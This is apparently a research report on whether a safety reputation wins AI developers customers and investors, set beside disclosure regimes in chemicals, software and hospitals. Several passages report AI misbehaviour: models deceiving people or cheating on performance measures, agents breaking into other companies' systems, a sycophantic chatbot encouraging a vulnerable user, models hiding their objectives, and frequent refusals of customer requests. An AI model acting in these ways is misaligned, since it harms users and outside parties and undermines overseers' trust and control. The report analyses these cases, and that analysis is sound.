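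## Whether customers and investors reward a reputation for safety

If a reputation for safety wins sales at all, it should win them from businesses. Businesses may be more demanding than the public about which AI companies they rely on, because they could lose customers if they choose badly. They also provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*.

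### How developers sell safety

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated sales sheet from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, lists "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines" among the benefits of its safety work. The sheet also presents Anthropic's more alarming research as a reason to buy, describing experiments in which models learned to deceive people or cheat on their performance measures and explaining how such behaviour could harm a client.

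One quoted customer, Don Permezel of the software company nCino, said the company asked each provider early on about its trust and security policy and thought Anthropic was ahead. Permezel was also impressed by how well the model performed, so safety wasn't the only attraction. Anthropic was still making the safety argument in October 2026, when its head of international business told Bloomberg that freely downloadable models carry "more risk". Bergen and Mackenzie noted in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic was facing growing competition from such models, which advocates say are cheaper.

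In *OpenAI Enterprise API Expands Offerings, Eyes Growth and Safety*, Snider (2024) asked Miqdad Jaffer, an OpenAI product lead, how the company differed from competitors. Jaffer put more weight on capability. He began with the quality of OpenAI's models and said that rivals were only catching up with one the company had finished training three years earlier. At the time, OpenAI was advertising better security and administrative controls, along with new discounts.

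These sales pitches combine two kinds of safety. A bank benefits directly if a model follows instructions and keeps the bank's secrets. It benefits much less if the model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the people protected are not the bank's customers. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says customers want to know whether a model does what they asked, which is the first kind of safety. Businesses could pay well for that kind without paying extra for protection against catastrophe.

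### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the clearest case of a developer giving up a customer over its limits on how people use its models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year, $200 million contract. Anthropic's terms barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, later tried to renegotiate those terms and insisted on being able to use the technology for any lawful purpose.

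Dario Amodei explained his refusal in a blog post on 26 February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), he argued that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. Talks failed the next day. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

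The department confirmed the label in a letter on 4 March. Amodei responded that it was limited in scope and need not affect the vast majority of customers. He also apologised for a leaked memo he had written on the night the talks failed, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. On 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Dubach reports. The district court largely sided with Anthropic again in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

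OpenAI took over the contract, according to Observer's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026). Anthropic's direct loss was small. The contract was worth about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year), which Particle News put at roughly $14 billion for February 2026. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported that all of Anthropic's government contracts together provided less than 1% of revenue.

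The larger danger was that private customers would leave too. Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* included a claim that businesses had "put pencils down" on Claude projects because of the label. A company that sells to the military might reasonably pause such projects while the courts decide what the label covers. In its S-1 filing in October, Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Eight months after the dispute began, it still said only that it "may" suffer material losses of revenue.

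Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on the weekend after the talks failed. Downloads are weak evidence of lasting support, since the app is free and the dispute publicized it, but they may lead to sales later. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the S-1 as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude often persuade their employers to buy it.

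The table shows Anthropic's revenue during the dispute. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, about 45% more than the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Together these figures imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second.

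| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | The Pentagon dispute becomes public |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from general release and later announces stricter rules on customer data |
| Third | $16.8 billion | OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems, and customers complain about Claude's refusals |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so the label did not do severe damage overall. But these figures cannot show whether standing up to the Pentagon won customers. Anthropic was short of computing power at the time and could give a departing customer's capacity to another, so its revenue might barely have changed even if many customers had left. For the same reason, extra demand from people who admired the refusal might not have increased its sales. Two clients also accounted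 for about a fifth of its revenue, so the total is weak evidence of what thousands of smaller buyers thought.

### What business buyers pay for

The main rival explanation for Anthropic's growth is that its models were better at coding. Kahn reported that Claude had led almost all the public coding benchmarks until late 2025, and that the coding tool Claude Code greatly increased its adoption. The design company Figma, which had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, chose Claude for a new product because the model's code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI but switched some features of its office software to Claude after finding it better at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models, and the system it built around Claude cut the time needed to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks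 to about 15 minutes.

Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. This suggests that safety matters most in regulated industries, where a leak or a wrong answer can be very expensive. Johnston's account is better evidence than a testimonial in a sales sheet, but Kahn was profiling a successful company and had little reason to interview businesses that tried Claude and chose something else.

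Distribution and price matter too. Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, made Claude easy to use for customers of its cloud computing service, the world's largest. Rob Thomas of IBM said that a coding tool the company was building needed Claude but would probably have been too expensive if it used only Claude. Kahn found that most businesses were willing to pay more for a model that was slightly more accurate on important tasks, but warned that this could change as the models became more alike.

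Two sets of figures put Anthropic slightly or clearly ahead of OpenAI in the business market, but neither shows why customers bought. A survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed those figures. In separate figures that the companies gave their own investors, Anthropic had $3.1 billion from selling access to its models through an API, and OpenAI had $2.9 billion.

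The polling company Morning Consult asked about reasons more directly. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink reports how strongly buyers associated eight AI brands with different needs. A positive score means buyers linked a brand with a need more often than expected for the brand's size.

| Need | Business decision-makers | IT decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | −1 | +1 |
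| Measurable value | −7 | −5 |

Anthropic did better on narrower questions of governance. It scored +6 among business decision-makers for governance that would satisfy an audit, while Google and OpenAI both had negative governance scores. But trustworthy AI was the most important need in the survey, and Anthropic had no clear advantage there despite years of publicity about safety. It was also the least used of the eight brands, and about half of buyers had never used it. Morning Consult, which sells brand research, recommended that Anthropic do more marketing. Its summary gives no dates or sample size, so small differences such as the one between −1 and +1 mean very little.

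Buyers may also want to know what they are accepting when they give a model their data and let it make decisions, which developers' safety reports do not address. The Business Times commentary *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, based on conversations with large Asian companies, argues that progress on AI safety does not by itself make a chief executive willing to connect an AI agent to the payroll. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the distinction between protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else.

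None of these surveys asked buyers to give anything up for safety. Most people would say they want an AI system to be safe, but the commercial question is whether they would accept a higher price, a weaker model or more blocked requests to get it.

### When safeguards cost sales

Anthropic's rules on customer data came close to testing this. Many businesses expect an AI company to delete their prompts and the model's answers immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep both for 30 days for customers using its Mythos and Fable models, to look for new kinds of cyberattack. It predicted the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

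Competitors did not adopt Anthropic's data retention policy. Customers objected to it, and OpenAI announced in August that it would let businesses use its models without any data being kept, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In November Anthropic introduced a compromise developed with more than 100 customers. Businesses still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds something suspicious, but only the customer can read the conversation.

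This episode resembles the disclosure game in which a company that acts alone loses customers to a rival. The outcome was better than the simplest version of that game predicts, because Anthropic found a way to keep some of the protection with less risk of losing customers. The compromise should help a company catch an employee or an intruder misusing its account, but it is weaker against a customer that is itself planning an attack, because that customer could ignore the alert.

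Refusals also drew complaints, including about Fable 5's filters. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), by September Anthropic was loosening some safeguards because its newest models refused requests so often, while OpenAI was limiting the release of its Astra model. Anthropic lets some security and biology researchers past its filters after checking who they are. In a report quoted in Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, it admitted that these checks could take days or weeks. A researcher with a deadline may use a competitor's model instead.

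Mowshowitz thought that the data rule had contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. He also mentioned that users disliked several of its recent models and were impressed by Astra, and that demand may be weaker in summer. The slowdown alone therefore can't show how much business Anthropic lost because of its safeguards. A recovery would be hard to interpret too, because Anthropic's next model, Opus 5.5, was better and 40% cheaper than an earlier version.

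### Scandals that did little commercial harm

If customers reward safety, they should also punish safety failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, one of the most serious incidents of the year. Yet Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. Anthropic had also admitted that its models had broken into outsiders' systems, so it was not an obviously blameless alternative for customers who wanted to punish OpenAI.

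In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. In one widely shared case, the chatbot encouraged a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had damaged trust. ChatGPT nonetheless had a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026). The quick withdrawal may have limited the damage, and people may also have stayed out of habit.

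Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has had worse scandals. It praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic. In early 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, later warned investors that such images could cause "user or advertiser backlash", Gizmodo reported. SpaceX still raised a record $75 billion when it first sold shares to the public.

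Investors in SpaceX were also buying a stake in its rocket and satellite businesses, so the sale was a poor test of what they thought of Grok. A better test may be Anthropic's 2026 agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business. Grok's record evidently did not deter even a company founded on concern for safety, at least when it badly needed computing power. But Anthropic was renting data centres, and a company choosing a chatbot for its own customers might have been more cautious.

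These cases show that a developer can survive a safety scandal, but the scandals may still have hurt its business, since nobody knows how many customers Grok would have had without them. There is also no case of a developer suffering a catastrophe to compare them with, and a catastrophe could change customers' behaviour far more than offensive posts did.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, Anthropic presents its reputation for safety as both an advantage and a risk. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But the company also warns that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

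The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The section includes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its length is not good evidence of candour. Companies routinely list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, saying long lists are common.

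Specific warnings are more informative than general ones. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if its own models were not to blame. King, Lenox and Barnett describe this kind of shared reputation, which limits what a company can gain from being careful. Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned as the models get better at hiding their objectives.

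Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the filing, and that it understated both the danger and its willingness to sacrifice revenue for safety. If he is right, the company or its advisers expected investors to see that willingness mainly as a cost. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* gave investors a financial reason to care about safety, since a failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and the loss of business customers.

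A premium valuation would not show that the market prefers safety to speed, although SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested it would. Investors also value Anthropic's growth, coding ability and other qualities. The company's earlier private valuations give no sign of a growing safety premium either. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, about 27 times its annualised revenue, and at $965 billion around the start of June, about 21 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. The valuation rose more slowly than revenue, as often happens when investors expect a company's growth to slow.

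Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November 2026. Four days later they were at $86.87, about 5% above the offering price of $83. That difference is too small to show whether investors value a reputation for safety. The listing lets researchers use event studies on Anthropic, measuring how its share price changes after news once movements in the whole market are allowed for. Researchers have already used this method to study software flaws. It can't be used to study how Anthropic's share price reacted to the Pentagon dispute or the summer's break-ins, because both happened before the shares were traded.

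### Separating reputation from quality

A good test would keep the product the same and change only what buyers know about its developer. A cloud company that sells models from several developers could first let business customers try the models on their own tasks with the names hidden, to measure quality without the influence of reputation. It would then reveal the names and show a random half of the customers an accurate summary of each developer's safety record, written by an independent evaluator.

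The cloud company would also offer random discounts, to put a price on any effect of the summaries. Suppose 40% of customers choose a certain developer without seeing a summary, and 44% choose it after seeing one. If a 5% discount has the same effect, the developer's safety record is worth about 5% of the price to these customers. Some summaries could cover only protections for the buyer, such as data security, and others only protections for the public, such as filters against biological weapons. Comparing their effects would show which kind of safety businesses pay for. The researchers would need to follow spending for several months, because customers learn how often a model refuses their requests only by using it.

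The same company's sales records could help to show how the Pentagon dispute affected demand for Claude. Suppose Claude's share of AI spending rose from 30% to 36% among businesses with no military work in the months after February 2026, but fell from 30% to 27% among military contractors. Both groups could buy the same models at the same prices, so the nine-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of how much the label reduced Claude's share among contractors, provided the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The six-point rise among the other businesses would be harder to explain, since it could reflect admiration for the refusal, free publicity or a better coding model.

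## Measured effects of disclosure in chemicals, software and medicine

AI companies have published safety information for only a few years, and researchers have measured little of its effect. Chemical makers, software companies and hospitals have decades of experience with disclosure. In each industry, the rules or habits of disclosure changed at a known time, so researchers could compare pollution, repair times or malpractice claims before and after the change.

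### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies. A late addition required manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical each factory released every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Most of the releases were legal and stayed legal. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) recounts that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in the reporting requirement, because publishing information seemed weak compared with limits backed by penalties.

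The first Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) figures came as a shock, with industry reporting 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals released into the air in a year. In 1985, Congressman Henry Waxman had estimated 80 million pounds a year, and companies had called this paranoid.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) measured how share prices reacted to the first release of data from the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in June 1989. It used an event study, which adjusts for movements in the whole market. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 0.5% on the day of the news, the shares should rise 0.6%. If they fall 0.2% instead, the "abnormal return" is −0.8%, or a loss of $4 million for a company worth $500 million. After this adjustment, companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were also more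 likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) pointed out a statistical weakness in this result. The usual tests treat each company as a separate piece of evidence, but the TRI news about every company came out on the same day. Anything else that hurt industrial shares that day would have affected many of them together. Suppose 100 companies have abnormal returns that typically vary by 2%. If the returns are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.2%, and an average fall of 0.5% looks convincing. A correlation of only 0.1 between companies raises the standard error to about 0.66%, and the same fall could easily be chance. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, the evidence of a fall was no longer significant. This makes Hamilton's $4.1 million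 figure much less certain, though it does not overturn his result for other industries.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when their emissions data came out went on to cut emissions more than others in their industry. Pressure from investors could explain this, but those companies may also have had more cheap ways to cut emissions, or more trouble with regulators.

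### Whether emissions really fell

Reported chemical releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to Graham and Miller. The decline slowed from about 7% a year until 1993 to 2% a year over the next five years. Releases have continued to fall since, and EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a 21% drop between 2014 and 2023.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to disclosure, because nobody tracked toxic releases before the TRI, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. A few factories also had a large effect on the totals, with 50 of almost 21,000 manufacturing sites accounting for 31% of releases in 1999. Some of the improvement happened only on paper, as when a company reclassified a process so that it no longer had to report it. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reduction in reported waste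 between 1991 and 1994 to such changes.

Bui's study of oil refineries gives the best account of what besides disclosure reduced pollution. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement was a by-product of regulating other pollutants, because equipment that removes those often removes toxic chemicals too. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they could use to make rules. This is plausible because most people who buy petrol live nowhere near the refinery and have little personal reason to act on its emissions data, whereas food labels describe effects on the buyer.

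Companies also estimated their own releases, and the law let them choose the method. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. The paper also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of figures in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented or carelessly rounded numbers often don't fit this pattern, and neither did the reports for lead and nitric acid. The lead figures seem to have become more accurate later, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014).

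The way pollution data were disclosed affected what companies did. Companies all reported the same chemicals on the same form, so journalists could print lists of the worst polluters. Graham and Miller found that executives wanted above all to get off the list by the following year, and favoured quick changes to cleaning and maintenance over slower redesigns. The lists ranked companies only by the weight of the chemicals they released, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched a website that let people rank local factories by the toxicity of their pollution as well. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

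### Responsible Care

The same trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had already tried to repair the industry's reputation by voluntary means. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, an example of the shared reputation that economists have modelled. In 1989 the association adopted Responsible Care, a code of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required its members to join.

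In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the TRI to test whether the code worked. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

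Members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, though this difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have shown impressive progress even if the code had contributed nothing. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

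Companies could easily free-ride on the code. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had never expelled a member for noncompliance, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They had the most to gain from a membership that made them look like other firms, and after an accident they could cite it as proof that they had followed accepted practice.

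King and Lenox cautioned that members may have looked dirtier at the start simply because they reported their emissions more honestly. They also noted that the study covered routine emissions and not accidents, which were the original reason for the code.

Later studies had more data and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method put the figure at 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very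 uncertain. The results for pollution and accidents may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, which gives it a reason to follow good advice on preventing one even if nobody checks.

### What outside certification changed

The industry replied to this criticism that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, as quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in the reform. From 2005 every member had to pass an audit by an independent, accredited firm.

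This was a good test of whether verification can make an ineffective voluntary code work. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

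A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them. The certificate did not require emissions to be below any particular level, so a badly polluting plant with good paperwork could pass. These studies are therefore weak evidence about audits that measure results. They may also have missed a modest benefit, since accidents are rare and emissions vary a lot from year to year.

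### Software flaws and share prices

Publishing a software flaw can help somebody exploit it, a problem that chemical companies do not have. Software companies also face less risk of lawsuits, because customers can seldom sue over a security flaw.

In a 2007 event study of 147 announcements of security flaws, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found that the software vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average. The fall was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors, in competitive markets and when the vendor had no fix ready at the time of the announcement. The announcements came on different days, so the study largely avoids the problem that Bui found in the TRI research. But Telang and Wattal gathered them from newspapers and industry sources, which tend to cover the more alarming flaws, and a short-lived fall in share price may have little to do with whether customers leave.

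According to an MIT database's summary of research by Telang, software vendors' share prices suffered no more when outsiders announced a flaw than when the vendors did so themselves. Experiments on stealing thunder suggest instead that a company should do better by announcing a flaw itself. According to the summary, a vendor does best to include the repair in a later update without mentioning the flaw. This follows if the company cares only about its share price, because silence avoids the loss if nobody exposes the flaw and makes it no larger if someone does. It would be a poor rule for customers, who may put off an update if they do not know that it closes a serious hole. Investors may also react differently from the participants in those experiments because they want to know what the flaw will cost, which may not depend much on who revealed it.

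### How researchers and vendors agreed on deadlines

For years, vendors had done more or less what that summary recommends. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the US government funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University, later named the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), to handle such emergencies. People who found flaws reported them to CERT/CC, which passed them to the vendor and published nothing until a fix existed. Many researchers complained that vendors did nothing about the reports for months or years. From 1993 some of them published full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with working attack code, to force vendors to act. Vendors replied that this gave criminals the means to attack, and in 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, called the practice "information anarchy".

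In 2000, CERT/CC offered a compromise. It would tell the vendor about a flaw privately, then publish it after 45 days whether or not there was a fix, with exceptions for unusual cases. This approach, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor time to repair the flaw and assures the researcher that the vendor cannot keep it secret.

The bargain depends on vendors working faster when publication is coming. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested this with records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, so that the average wait is 50 days. Publication raises the daily chance to about 4.7% and cuts the average wait to 21 days. The study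 itself estimated that instant disclosure speeds up a patch by almost 29 days, which is close to the reduction in this example. Vendors also took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a trusted intermediary helps.

The published flaws were not chosen at random, so they may have been more urgent or easier to fix than the others. The data are also old, dating from between 2001 and 2003 according to the programming blog Shape of Code (2016).

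A later study by two security firms, described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, was less favourable. It examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that publishing attack code before a patch existed did not make companies act faster and gave criminals a head start. The findings differ partly because Arora and colleagues studied the disclosure of flaws, while the later study examined the release of working attack code, which is far more useful to criminals. The later sample also left out every flaw that a vendor fixed before anyone could exploit it, where pressure would have done the most good.

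In practice, most of the industry accepted deadlines for fixing flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days since 2014, and reported in 2020 that they had fixed 97.7% of the flaws in time. Some disagreement continued, but it was about the length of the deadline. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix. Microsoft objected, and Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way.

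### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Hospitals used to say as little as possible after an error, on their lawyers' advice. This was reasonable, because most patients injured by medical mistakes never sue and many do not know that a mistake occurred, so telling them could produce many new claims. David Studdert and colleagues modelled this in 2007 and judged that disclosure was very unlikely to reduce the number or cost of lawsuits.

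In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began investigating when patients were harmed and telling them what it found. If the care had been poor, the hospital apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues measured the results using 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

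| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims each month, per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits each month, per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Claims fell instead of surging, and the cost of liability fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The data were also consistent with a fall in claims of anywhere from 5% to 56%. The health system employed its own doctors and insured itself, which let it make offers quickly. A hospital that must first get the agreement of several independent doctors and their insurers would find this much harder.

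Replications have had mixed results. A 2016 study of a programme at the University of Illinois reported large falls in claims and costs. In a stronger 2018 study, Kachalia and another group of colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the approach with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse than before. The safest reading is that hospitals can admit errors without paying more, and that Michigan's large savings were partly due to luck or favourable circumstances.

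An apology on its own seems to achieve less. Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, hoping that more apologies would lead to fewer lawsuits. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws made little difference to surgeons but increased other doctors' risk of being sued. An apology can alert a patient to an error that was not obvious, and if it comes without an offer of compensation, the patient's remaining option is to sue.

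None of this evidence measures trust directly. A patient who accepts a prompt offer may trust the hospital more, or may be relieved to avoid two years of litigation.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Disclosure had the clearest effects where outsiders could compare companies, and AI developers mostly do not allow such comparisons. Each developer designs many of its own tests, so nobody could use system cards to list the worst developers, as journalists did for chemical companies with the Toxics Release Inventory. A common measure would need careful design, however. If developers had to publish a simple count of unrepaired jailbreaks, a company could improve its figure by fixing fifty trivial ones and leaving a universal one open, much as chemical companies could improve their rankings by cutting heavy but fairly harmless waste.

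Outsiders can verify some claims. The EPA's monitors caught errors because they measured the air outside the factory instead of relying on the factory's reports. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing by governments and independent researchers, who attack released models to see whether the safeguards hold. They cannot test models that a company uses only internally, or see its records of past misuse, unless the company gives them access. An audit that tried to break the safeguards would be more useful than one confirming that a developer has a safety framework and follows its procedures. The latter would be much like the Responsible Care certificates, which had no measurable effect on emissions.

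Investors reacted less badly when a software company announced a problem together with its solution. AI developers can update a model on their own servers for every customer at once, whereas many computer users leave patches uninstalled for months. But a software patch usually removes a particular mistake in the code, and a tester can confirm that it is gone, while blocking a jailbreak may stop only one way of wording it. Developers also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A 90-day deadline therefore suits a narrow jailbreak of a hosted model fairly well, but it would make less sense for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

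An AI developer that stays silent about a problem faces consequences mainly when somebody else knows about it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can threaten to publish it, as Bugtraq's users did with software flaws. But people at risk from a gap in an internal filter would not know they were at risk, so they could not sue, as an injured patient can, or set a deadline for a fix.

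## What AI developers disclose, and who leads or follows

Because AI developers' safety documents are hard to compare, outside groups have built their own rankings of the companies.

### What the scorecards measure

The broadest ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

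| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | F |

Each of the top three companies got its best grade for information sharing and its worst for existential safety. Anthropic would still lead if information sharing were left out. The simple average of its six grades is 2.55, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3. Without information sharing, its average falls to 2.40, compared with 1.98 for OpenAI.

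But the panel could judge only what it could see, so disclosure affects the grades in every area. A company that took safety seriously but published little would look careless. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek's system card for a new model mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not tell.

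Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reject that statement and still test its models well. The panellists chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed.

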